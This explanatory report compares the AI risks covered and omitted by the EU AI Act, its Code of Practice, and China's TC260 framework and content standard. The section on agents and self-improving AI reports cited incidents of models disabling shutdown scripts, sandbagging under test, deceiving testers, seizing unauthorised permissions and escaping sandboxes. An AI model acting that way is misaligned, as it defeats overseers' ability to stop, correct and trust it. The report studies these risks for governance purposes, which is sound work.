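# Which risks each national and institutional AI framework leaves out

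## What does it mean for an AI framework to leave a risk out?

An AI framework is a document in which an institution sets out the AI risks that people should manage. Some frameworks are laws, while others are not binding. Governments, standards bodies, churches and AI companies have all written them, and their lists of risks differ. Omissions are normal. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) sorted the contents of 65 classifications of AI risk into 24 kinds, and none of the classifications contained all 24. What an omission means depends a good deal on who wrote the document and how binding it is.

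### Five families of framework

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is a regulation, a form of EU law that applies directly in every member state. It covers those who sell or use AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. For the most capable of these, it adds duties about "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risks specific to such models. A companion Code of Practice describes how developers can meet those duties. The Code is voluntary, according to the chairs who led the drafting of its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute hosts. Not all of the Act applies yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postpones many duties for "high-risk" systems,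 such as those that employers and schools use, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

China's central text is the AI Safety Governance Framework, written by TC260, a national technical committee on cybersecurity. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls TC260 the country's most influential AI standards body. TC260 released version 1.0 in 2024 and version 3.0 in September 2026. It worked with research institutes and companies under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator (Xinhua, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). The law firm Haynes Boone, in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, described version 1.0 as non-binding guidance for developers, service providers and users. That slightly understates its force, because SESEC, which follows Chinese standardisation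 for European standards bodies, expected new Chinese standards to adopt the framework's basic elements. Some Chinese national standards are mandatory, and a regulator or a contract can require a company to follow those that are only recommended.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, has no power to regulate AI companies. It published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 and a companion profile on generative AI in 2024. Both are voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI, so ignoring them breaks no law.

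Religious documents include papal encyclicals (letters in which a pope sets out teaching), notes from Vatican offices, statements by Protestant denominations, and declarations signed by several faiths. They are written for believers and often for everyone else. Their force is moral, and no inspector checks compliance. How much assent a believer owes depends on the tradition and the kind of document.

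In a frontier safety policy, an AI company publishes its own rules for testing its most capable models for severe dangers and for responding to what it finds. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), for example, presented the third version of Google DeepMind's policy. These policies are commitments that the company itself can rewrite, but they are not always separate from the law. The evaluation group METR took most of its template for such policies, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), from the EU's Code of Practice. Companies also publish acceptable use policies, which list things that customers may not do with a model. These often deal with quite different risks, so a reader who looks at only one of the two documents can miss risks that the other covers.

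### Four ways to leave a risk out

Slattery and colleagues define an AI risk, following the Society for Risk Analysis, as the possibility of an "unfortunate occurrence" associated with developing or deploying AI. This definition is very broad, so comparisons usually use risk categories, which are named types of harm that group specific risks. Discrimination is a category, and a hiring tool that ranks women below equally qualified men is a specific risk within it. Two categories come up constantly in discussions of advanced models. One is the risk that a model helps someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. The other is loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. An author can name a category and still miss the specific risk a reader cares about. For example, someone who writes that AI may discriminate may not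 have considered speech recognition that fails for some accents.

People who complain that a framework "leaves out" a risk can mean four different things. The simplest is silence, where the risk does not appear and the authors neither state nor explain the omission.

A framework can also mention a risk without covering it, by naming the risk but not specifying what anyone must do about it. For example, it might mention that AI may displace workers, then move on to the next topic. A keyword search will not catch this kind of omission, because the keyword is there.

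Authors can also state an omission openly, in a scope exclusion. The standard example is Article 2 of the EU AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. It says the Act does not apply to AI systems "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Because this exclusion depends on a system's purpose rather than the type of harm, it narrows every risk category at once. The Act does not cover an army's targeting software, however badly it discriminates or malfunctions, but it does cover similar image-recognition software if the maker sells it to supermarkets. A reader who goes through the Act category by category can easily miss the exclusion.

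Finally, an institution may leave a risk to another rule. Recital 24 of the Act (recitals are introductory paragraphs that give the legislators' reasons) does this openly, describing public international law as the more appropriate legal framework for military and defence uses. Military AI is therefore both excluded and left to another rule. Often, though, drafters do not name the other rule. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, in a note on *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, writes that one motive for the Act was to address concerns that existing legislation did not yet sufficiently cover. If so, some harms may be missing from the Act because legislators thought an older statute dealt with them. Readers can distinguish this from silence only if they know the older statute, and they would still need to check whether it actually protects anyone.

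Calling an omission a "blind spot" is a stronger claim than any of these. It means that the omission is best explained by the institution's position, and not by a deliberate division of labour with other rules. Anyone can confirm an omission by reading the document, but inferring its cause takes evidence from elsewhere. For example, if a company's safety policy doesn't mention the risk of AI companies gaining too much economic power, the company may be overlooking the risk because it would hold that power, or it may think the risk is a matter for competition law.

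### One list for five vocabularies

Differences in terminology make omissions hard to count. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI risk repository*, the journal version of the same project, that one word can describe different problems and different words can describe the same one. In the EU AI Act, for example, "systemic risk" concerns the most capable general-purpose models, while to a banking supervisor it means a failure that spreads through the financial system. Translation adds to the ambiguity. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which is why the official English title of TC260's framework is *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), while Haynes Boone's headline about version 1.0 uses "Security" in place of "Safety".

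The way round this is to read every document against one common list. The reader ignores the authors' own headings and asks, for each line of the list, whether the document describes that harm under any name. The MIT AI Risk taxonomy is a suitable list. It has 7 domains, which divide into 24 subdomains, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines each of them. In plain words they come to this:

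| Domain | What can go wrong | Subdomains |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | AI treats some groups unfairly, works worse for them, or exposes people to harmful content | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | AI leaks or infers private facts, or attackers exploit weaknesses in the AI system | Compromise of privacy; security vulnerabilities and attacks |
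| Misinformation | AI spreads falsehoods without anybody intending it, and people lose a shared picture of reality | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem |
| Malicious actors | People use AI to do harm on purpose | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm |
| Human-computer interaction | People lean on AI too heavily or hand it decisions that they should keep | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency and autonomy |
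| Socioeconomic and environmental | AI shifts power, income and work, developers race each other, oversight lags, the environment suffers | Power centralization; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | The AI is unreliable, opaque or dangerous, or acts against people's aims | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

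(The subdomains also have numbers, but the 2024 paper and the website number fraud and weapons in opposite order, so the names are safer.)

Slattery and colleagues started with an earlier taxonomy by Weidinger and others. They sorted risks from published classifications into its categories, changed the categories when a risk did not fit, and placed 87% of 1,612 risks. Some risks do not fit neatly into one category. Loss of control, for instance, is split between two. A system that resists correction belongs under AI pursuing its own goals, while cases where people gradually hand over their decisions belong under loss of human agency.

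For each line there is then the question of how much the document contains. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, use a three-point scale:

- **None.** The document does not mention the risk.
- **Minimal.** There is a brief mention, a few sentences at most, with no specific measures.
- **Good.** The document sets out comprehensive measures with clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more.

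Minimal coverage, as Hung and colleagues use the term, is thus only a mention in the sense above. They also require the document to address the risk itself. A text that sets up an oversight board gets no credit under "governance failure" unless it also describes how such a board might fail. This rule is easy to break. When the MIT AI Risk Initiative had a language model score about a thousand documents, it found that the model tended to credit coverage wherever there was governance-related language. The Initiative asks readers to treat the scores as signs of broad patterns, not precise measurements.

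### A worked example

Environmental harm, in the taxonomy, is damage that comes from developing and running AI, for example through the energy that data centres consume. Here is an invented clause on the subject:

> Developers should bear in mind that training large AI models consumes electricity and water and may add to carbon emissions.

The harm is there, and AI causes it, so the clause is a mention and scores "minimal". It can score no higher because nobody has to do anything. A developer who has read the sentence has already complied with it. Now suppose that the drafters try again:

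> Before training a large model, the developer shall estimate the electricity, water and carbon emissions involved and publish the estimate. If the emissions exceed the limit in Annex A, training shall not begin until the authority has approved a plan to reduce them. The developer shall measure actual use and report it to the authority within 60 days after training ends.

This version scores "good" because it assigns the duty to a particular party, sets a limit, and specifies a consequence for exceeding it. Very few real documents do all three. Hung and colleagues put 2 of the 38 US federal documents that mention environmental harm in the top class.

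Some variants are harder to score. "AI shall help society to meet its climate targets" scores "none" because it treats the environment only as something AI benefits. Article 1 of the EU AI Act is a borderline case. Eduverse's copy, *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, lists environmental protection among the things the Act should secure "against the harmful effects of AI systems". Taken alone, that counts as a mention, and only the rest of the Act can show whether any measures follow.

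A one-line ban, such as "Developers shall not train AI models on electricity from coal," doesn't fit any score on the scale. It is more than a mention because it forbids something specific, but it has no procedures and is much shorter than a paragraph. The scale combines how much detail a text contains with whether it requires anything, so a scorer has to decide case by case. The scale also ignores legal force, so the redrafted clause above would score "good" in either a statute or a voluntary guide.

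### Limits of the list

The choices made in building the taxonomy also affect what a comparison can find. Slattery and colleagues searched only for English-language documents, because they lacked the resources for translation, and they excluded classifications that apply to a single location. Their 65 sources still include TC260's 2024 framework and a NIST document from the same year. Two of the five families therefore contributed to the list they would be measured against, which probably makes them look a little more complete than they would against another list. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a forum post, uses a different list. It scores policies on eight categories, including "Alignment & Control" and "Long-term / Existential", but has no separate category for discrimination or the environment.

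Religious concerns are the hardest to fit into the risk categories of Slattery and colleagues, and some have no natural place there. The sources are sorted into journal articles, preprints, conference papers and industry reports. A scorer could file the worry that people will make an idol of a machine under overreliance, which includes misplaced trust and emotional dependence. But that subdomain covers harm to users and to their relationships with other people, while the believer is concerned with what a person owes to God. The AI welfare subdomain is an even odder fit. It concerns how people should treat AI systems that might be sentient, so a writer who thinks the danger lies in treating machines as persons at all would be filed there despite having the opposite concern. It is more honest to record concerns that fit no subdomain separately than to force them into one or drop them.

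A framework that names more risks is not necessarily better, because naming a risk takes only one sentence. A pamphlet with a sentence on each of the 24 subdomains would cover more of them than any document in the 2024 collection, where the highest count was 19, but it would protect nobody. A company policy that dealt only with CBRN weapons would cover two subdomains at most, even if it obliged the company to test every model and hold back the ones that failed. Hung and colleagues warn that extensive coverage does not guarantee effective governance. Slattery and colleagues also catalogue risks without ranking them, so a simple count gives homogenised music the same weight as a biological weapon.

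## Which risks does the EU AI Act name, and which does it exclude?

The EU AI Act has no single list of the risks it covers. It has four sets of rules, on banned practices, high-risk uses, transparency and general-purpose models, and readers usually have to infer which harm each rule is meant to address. Only the articles and annexes impose duties. Recitals are not binding on their own, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a reference page. This matters because some of the gravest risks, such as AI-assisted CBRN weapons, are named only in a recital.

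The Digital Omnibus, a regulation of July 2026, amended all four sets. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains the current wording.

### Banned practices

Article 5 forbids some practices, and most of its bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Two of the bans concern manipulation. Nobody may sell or use an AI system that distorts people's behaviour through subliminal or deceptive techniques, or one that exploits a person's age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

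Most of the others concern surveillance and profiling:

- scoring people on their social behaviour, if the score leads to unjustified treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated context
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
- building facial recognition databases by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
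- using biometric data to infer an individual's race, politics, union membership, religion or sexual orientation
- live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places

The police ban has wide exceptions. Officers may still use live identification to look for missing people and trafficking victims, prevent a terrorist attack, or find suspects in listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years. They normally need permission from a judge or an independent authority first, but in an emergency they can start at once and apply within 24 hours. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also banned certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

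A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The bans are the strictest rules in the Act. They all concern things that people do to other people with AI, and none covers an AI system that escapes its operators' control.

### High-risk uses and products

A system can count as high-risk in two ways. The first is through its use. Annex III lists eight areas:

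| Area | Examples of high-risk uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance; inferring emotions or sensitive attributes |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic, digital infrastructure, or water, gas, heating and electricity supply |
| Education | Deciding on admissions, marking work, detecting cheating in tests |
| Employment | Filtering job applications, deciding on promotion and dismissal, monitoring staff |
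| Essential services | Assessing claims for public benefits, credit scoring, pricing life and health insurance, sorting emergency calls |
| Law enforcement | Polygraphs, judging the reliability of evidence, assessing the risk of reoffending |
| Migration and borders | Assessing the risk that a traveller poses, examining asylum and visa applications |
| Justice and democracy | Helping judges to apply the law; influencing how people vote |

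A provider can avoid the high-risk label by showing that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task, but a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

AI also counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, and the product must pass an outside assessment before sale. These product types include toys, lifts and medical devices. Cars, trains, ships and aircraft are in a separate group, to which most of the Act does not apply directly. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes the rules for each sector. The Omnibus moved machinery into this second group to avoid overlapping rules. To prevent a gap, the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery regulation, which should apply by 2 August 2028.

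Under Article 9, providers of high-risk systems must identify and reduce foreseeable risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights". The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) list more specific problems: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness, attacks by third parties and lack of transparency. The binding text covers bias in the most detail. Article 10 requires providers to examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and to take measures against them. For systems outside the high-risk group, the new Article 4a permits providers and deployers to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when they need it to find bias, but states that they have no obligation to look for bias.

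Article 9(3) excludes many harms by limiting risk management to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information. The maker of a hiring tool can test it for bias against women, but the article leaves out the loss of recruiters' jobs, because no design change will make an employer keep them.

### The new dates

Providers do not yet have to meet these high-risk duties. The Omnibus postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It left the general application date of 2 August 2026 unchanged (Future of Privacy Forum [FPF], 2026).

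The European Parliament and Council said that keeping the old dates would have raised costs too much, because the technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise companies were not ready on time. They presented the delay as a change in timing only, with no reduction in the level of protection.

For systems already on the market, though, the delay can become permanent. Article 111 exempts a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date, unless its design later changes significantly. According to the Omnibus recitals, this exemption covers a whole type and model. If a company lawfully sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same tool for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. A discriminatory hiring tool, a standard example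 of AI risk, is therefore on the Act's list but may still avoid its duties.

### Transparency

Article 50 deals with deception. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. They must also put machine-readable marks on synthetic audio, images, video and text. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose it. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a human has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. Those who use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation must tell the people exposed to it that it is operating. These rules apply now. Providers of generators already on the market in August 2026 had until 2 December to add the marks.

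Article 50 requires disclosure of where content came from but does not require the content to be true. A chatbot that invents a drug dosage complies as long as the user knows it is a chatbot and the output is marked as AI-generated. In the MIT taxonomy's terms, Article 50 addresses disinformation more than unintentional false information.

### Systemic risk and the Code of Practice

The fourth set of rules covers general-purpose models. All developers of these models must have a policy for complying with copyright law, and all except certain open-source developers must provide some documentation. Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to test their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to fall into this category if its training took more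 than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

Article 3 defines systemic risk by three conditions:

1. The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
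3. It can spread at scale along the value chain, for instance through the products that other companies build on the model.

Articles 51 to 56, the chapter on general-purpose models, name no systemic risks. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page gives examples: major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, models that copy themselves or train other models, discrimination, disinformation and harm to privacy. This is the broadest list of risks connected with the Act, and it is explicitly not exhaustive.

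The Code of Practice of July 2025 turns this into a procedure. Providers who sign its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) must always assess four risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as:

- CBRN threats
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Providers must also look for other risks. Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025) describe this process in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. The provider starts from five broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. It then examines possible sources of risk, including 14 model capabilities, 10 tendencies (such as hallucination, discriminatory bias and collusion with other models) and 13 features of how a model is deployed, all listed in the Code. Finally, the provider decides which of the risks it has found are systemic. Discrimination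 can thus enter the assessment, but the provider can conclude that it is not systemic.

The Code's list is not part of the law, but under Article 55 providers who do not sign must show the Commission that they have other adequate means of complying. Hacker and colleagues wrote that signatories enjoy a presumption of conformity, meaning regulators would assume they comply unless someone shows otherwise. The Omnibus recitals now state that codes do not grant this presumption. The Omnibus also took away the Commission's power to make a code generally valid across the EU. The Commission can still enforce the underlying duty. It can ask a provider to restrict or recall a model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

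Hacker and colleagues object that the Code sidelines discrimination, false information and the environment. They say the working groups that drafted it disagreed over whether to concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal weight to harms people already suffer, and that large US companies and "the existential risk lobby" wanted to concentrate on extreme dangers. They concede that those groups had a valid legal argument. The Act's definition covers risks specific to the most advanced models, and the drafters of a code cannot change it. Discrimination is hardly specific to those models, since ordinary machine-learning systems have discriminated since the 2010s.

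That argument explains only part of the gap. Simpler systems can manipulate people too, yet harmful manipulation is one of the four named risks. The drafters evidently had some discretion to treat a familiar harm as systemic when a very capable model causes it, and they used it for manipulation but not for discrimination. Hacker and colleagues would change the definition itself, because a less advanced model can also do large-scale damage if enough institutions depend on it.

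### What the Act excludes openly

The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether an army or a private contractor operates them. Despite the word "exclusively", a system sold for civilian or police work also falls outside the Act when it is used for military or national security purposes, under recital 24, which the data-protection firm DATUREX reproduces. If the army buys the same image-recognition software as a supermarket, the Act governs the supermarket's use but not the army's.

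In recital 24, the legislators justified the exclusion by citing public international law and Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to each member state. The argument from Article 4(2) concerns who has the power to make rules, not how dangerous the excluded uses are. It also does not guarantee that a member state has written its own rules for the AI that its intelligence service uses.

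The Act excludes research in two ways. It does not apply to AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, or to research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service. The second exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions. The legislators wrote in recital 25 that the Act should respect the freedom of science and not undermine research.

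Applying the rules only from release makes sense for most products, since a credit-scoring tool cannot affect anyone's loan application before a bank uses it. It makes less sense for loss of control or the theft of a dangerous model, because either could happen while the model is still inside the company. The Act is not entirely consistent on this point. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess risks that may stem from development, but the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before release. The Code of Practice, which companies can decline to sign, partly closes this gap. According to ALLAI (2025), signatories commit to carrying out the risk assessment before major decisions, including large training runs.

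The Act also has smaller exclusions. People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duties as deployers, so someone who makes a deepfake of a neighbour as a private joke does not have to label it under the Act. Free and open-source systems are exempt unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5 or 50. Foreign police and courts that cooperate with EU authorities are exempt if they provide adequate safeguards for fundamental rights.

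### Four risks with little or no coverage

The EU AI Act classes a system as high-risk if an employer uses it to choose which workers to dismiss, but none of the Act's high-risk rules, bans, transparency duties or model rules applies to a decision to dismiss workers because AI can now do their work. The Commission cannot easily fill this gap, because Article 7 lets it add uses to Annex III only within the eight existing areas, and only where the system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights. Mass unemployment might in theory count as a systemic risk to "society as a whole", but neither the definition of systemic risk nor recital 110 mentions jobs. Article 2 lets member states protect workers better where employers use AI, but doesn't require them to, so job loss is closer to an omission than to a risk that the legislators assigned to another law.

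The Act does mention the environment repeatedly. Article 1 refers to it, and Article 3 counts serious harm to the environment as a "serious incident". Article 95 encourages voluntary codes of conduct on energy-efficient design. Under Article 46, the environment can also be a reason to use AI sooner, because an authority can let a high-risk system onto the market before its assessment is complete if environmental protection urgently requires it.

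The Act's most concrete environmental duty, in Annex XI, requires developers of general-purpose models to record a model's known or estimated energy consumption and give the record to the authorities on request. They do not have to publish the figure, keep it below any limit, or record water use or carbon emissions. Open-source developers are exempt unless their model poses systemic risk. By August 2028 the Commission must report on progress towards standards for energy-efficient models and consider whether binding measures are necessary. These provisions impose real duties, but they are weak compared with a hypothetical clause that sets a limit and an approval procedure.

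Hacker and colleagues think that environmental protection arguably counts as a fundamental right under the Act. Article 1 offers some support, because it refers to the fundamental rights in the EU's Charter, "including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection". If courts agreed, Article 9 would require providers of high-risk systems to manage environmental risks, even though it does not mention the environment.

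The Act uses the word "power" to describe an imbalance between the deployer of an AI system and the people affected, such as a welfare office and a claimant. The Commission must take account of any such imbalance when it considers adding a use to Annex III. This is a different concern from the risk that a few companies or governments could use AI to gain lasting control over an economy or a state. The rules on general-purpose models come closest to addressing that risk. Under Annex XIII, for example, the Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. But reach is relevant there because it spreads a model's dangers, and the developer's own influence is not one of those dangers. The legislators justified the help the Act gives small companies, such as priority access to the EU-level testing programme,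 by the administrative burden on small firms and the need to foster innovation.

Emotional dependence on a chatbot is the hardest of the four risks to classify. Annex III does not include companion apps, so the nearest rules are Article 5's two bans on manipulation. Suppose an app sends a 14-year-old pleading messages whenever she tries to log off, and she stops sleeping and going to school. The maker may well be exploiting her age in a way that distorts her behaviour and harms her, which Article 5 forbids. Now suppose a widower of 60 spends six hours a day talking to a polite, honest chatbot and gradually gives up his friends. Nobody has deceived him, and loneliness is not on Article 5's list of vulnerabilities, unless a court interprets "social situation" broadly enough to include it.

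The transparency rules would not help the chatbot's user much, because he already knows he is talking to a machine. The rules on emotion recognition probably would not apply either, even if the chatbot tracked his mood closely. Article 3 defines an emotion recognition system as one that works from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, and the chatbot has only the text he types. The Commission must consider every year whether to amend Article 5 and Annex III, so it could propose a rule for companion apps.

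## Which risks do China's AI standards name, and which are missing?

Readers of the EU AI Act have to infer many of its risks from its duties. China's AI Safety Governance Framework is easier to search, because its authors built it around a classification of risks and then set out countermeasures for each class. In version 3.0, of September 2026, TC260 sorts risks by where they come from:

- inherent risks, which come from weaknesses in the technology itself
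- application risks, which arise when people use AI as a tool, including by mistake or with bad intent
- derivative risks, which are AI's wider effects on social structure, the environment, culture and ethics, and possibly AI escaping human control

The class of inherent risks covers models, algorithms, data and computing infrastructure. Many of these risks would be familiar to a European regulator: invented facts, opaque reasoning, bias, poisoned training data and leaks of personal information. TC260 also warns that outsiders can hardly audit the safety rules inside a closed model, while users of an open model can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot then repair every copy.

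One inherent risk TC260 names is that "certain countries" use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off supplies of chips, software and services. This fits the MIT taxonomy poorly, because the danger is China not getting the AI it wants, rather than an AI system causing harm.

### Agents, robots and self-improving AI

The inherent class also includes models that break rules to finish a task. They may obtain permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive the people testing them, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. TC260 cites reported incidents in which some models rewrote or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and some deliberately performed worse after working out that they were being tested. Others broke out of an isolated test environment and into real external systems to improve their scores.

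TC260 addresses loss of control under three classes of risk. It lists misbehaving models as an inherent risk, agents that lose track of their goals as an application risk, and escape from human control as a derivative risk.

Version 3.0 has a separate heading for AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools), which covers four kinds of failure. For example, an agent that books an employee's travel might have more access rights than it needs, or misunderstand what the employee wants. An attacker might tamper with the booking tool the agent uses, or plant false information in the agent's memory. An appendix of about nine pages explains how to manage such risks.

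Robots and other AI systems with bodies also have their own heading. A robot can injure someone if bad lighting or a deliberately misleading signal makes it misread its surroundings. TC260 adds risks from close contact with people, such as emotional dependence on a care robot or manipulation by one. (China has separate rules for companion chatbots.) TC260 also covers groups of machines, where one faulty vehicle or warehouse robot can set off a chain of failures.

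A third heading covers three cyberattack risks: AI makes attacks easier, existing defences fall behind, and an agent pursuing a legitimate task attacks a computer system without being told to. The last can happen without anyone intending harm, unlike the practices that the EU bans in Article 5.

The most far-reaching warning is in the preface, where TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own development through models that learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It says that whether the technology's pace and direction will exceed what people can predict and control "needs attention and vigilance" (in translation). The preface only mentions this risk, without requiring anyone to act on it. TC260 goes a little further in the framework's fifth governance principle, calling for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI always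 remains under human control, but it doesn't specify when a developer should stop.

### What each version added

Sources disagree about whether derivative risks first appeared in version 1.0 or 2.0 of the framework. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), an interview with the law scholar Wen Yuheng, describes version 1.0 as focused on inherent and application risks, with derivative risks added in 2.0. An earlier China Daily report (2025) also presents the derivative category as new in 2.0. But Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a comparison of the first two versions, lists derivative risks under 1.0, including job losses, data centres' electricity use and AI that develops self-awareness. Most likely, the category was new in 2.0 but several of the harms in it were already in 1.0.

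The framework has covered loss of control since 2024. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, version 1.0 says it cannot rule out a future AI that obtains resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control. Version 2.0 adds that this might follow a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, and it makes preventing loss of control a governance principle. Sheehan and Singer found matching countermeasures in 2.0, such as "circuit breakers" for extreme situations and a requirement that humans keep the final decision at critical stages. Version 3.0 adds the reported incidents, so TC260 now treats part of the risk as already happening.

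On CBRN weapons, version 2.0 mainly adds detail to version 1.0. According to Geopolitechs, version 1.0 named the danger that AI could help malicious actors get knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons. Version 2.0 explains, as China Daily reported, that developers train models on very broad data, which may include the basics of weapons science, and that some systems can also look up further material. Extremists could combine the two to design, make and use weapons. One countermeasure, according to Sheehan and Singer, is to keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training. This is more specific than recital 110 of the EU AI Act, which names CBRN risks without saying what a developer should do about them.

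Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open models. It warned that a defect in an open model can spread to every product built on it, and that criminals could more easily train malicious models. They found the remedy unsatisfying because it was only a sentence saying that people should assess the spread of such defects more thoroughly. Version 3.0 seems stricter. In a television interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the presenter said that it sets out prohibited acts in downloading and using open models.

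Version 1.0 mentions jobs only vaguely, in a reference to AI "transforming traditional views on employment, fertility, and education". Version 2.0 states plainly that AI makes labour less valuable as a factor of production and sharply reduces demand for traditional work. It also warns that people who rely on AI could lose the ability to learn and create independently. The EU AI Act has nothing comparable on jobs. However, version 3.0 devotes only about a page of the Chinese text to countermeasures for all derivative risks combined.

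### How worried are Chinese officials?

The framework's growing coverage of loss of control could reflect real concern or a wish to appear responsible abroad. TC260 issues official English translations, which suggests that it wants foreign readers. But Sheehan and Singer think the framework is mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. They point out that version 2.0 came out at a domestic cybersecurity event, although the release could have waited a week for the United Nations General Assembly, and that version 1.0 had already led to new Chinese standards.

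Officials and their advisers have also stressed the need to keep AI under human control. *Special Edition*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, reported that Zheng Nanning, an expert who had briefed the Politburo on AI, warned of loss of control through recursive self-improvement. An expert commentary on the internet regulator's website, cited by The Straits Times, said the control principle in version 2.0 of the framework was meant to guard against threats to human survival and development. The first principle of version 3.0 calls for timely measures against risks to "human survival and development" (in translation). President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control".

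Chinese institutions can name a risk to human survival and still consider it remote. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged loss of control but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes most Chinese policymakers as seeing AI as powerful but governable. The framework fits that description, since TC260 calls promoting innovation its "first priority" and none of the framework's five principles proposes slowing development.

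### The 31 content risks

China's national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, has a much narrower subject, mainly the content of a model's training data and answers. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET's English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), lists Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security among the many organisations that drafted the standard.

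Appendix A of the standard names 31 risks in five groups:

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "core socialist values" | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power; damaging the country's image; promoting separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, occupation or health |
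| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property; disclosing trade secrets; unfair competition |
| Infringement of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, reputation, privacy or personal information |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or unreliable answers, for instance in a medical service |

Discrimination has the most entries, but the number of entries is a poor guide to priorities. Sheehan and Singer say that control over politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, and that discrimination, privacy and jobs have been secondary.

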